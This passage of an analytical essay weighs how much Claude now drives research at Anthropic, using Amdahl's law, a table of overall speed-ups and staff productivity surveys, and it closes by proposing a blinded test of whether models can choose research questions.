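These figures could mean that humans are directing less of the research, since the share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Some evidence also suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to do next. According to gentic.news, a weak source that summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model's choice of the next step in research sessions beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. How impressive this is depends on which sessions Anthropic used and who judged the choices. If the researcher had taken a wrong turn in most of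 those sessions, the human choices would look worse than usual.

The other reading is that the human part limits progress, however small it becomes. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is 100 times as fast |
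|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code.

Both readings fit the same formula, but they disagree about how small the human part can get. If it takes half the time, the overall gain stays below a factor of two, while if it takes 1%, the gain could reach almost 100. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where people keep control of the direction, but it expects that a company of 100 people on this path could do the work of at least 10,000.

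The formula also leaves out the quality of the decisions. When a trial takes 30 minutes and produces a score, as in the alignment experiment, an agent can try 150 ideas without knowing in advance which one is good. Good judgment matters much more when a trial takes six months, because a poor choice wastes that time. Human direction may therefore become unimportant in some research long before it does in the rest.

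Staff estimates can't settle how much AI has accelerated research so far. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised output about fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. People can't easily tell how long their work would have taken without AI, and more output doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

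The companies' other figures show that people still choose the research questions. This is consistent with both readings, since people may choose them because models can't do it well or because nobody has yet let a model try. Outsiders can't tell which is true from records that omit failures and that the companies select and rate themselves. The shadow evaluations included failures and outside judgment, but the agent didn't choose its own question. A company could test this by letting a model choose the questions for a random half of its small projects and having outside experts judge all the results without knowing whether a person or a model chose the question.
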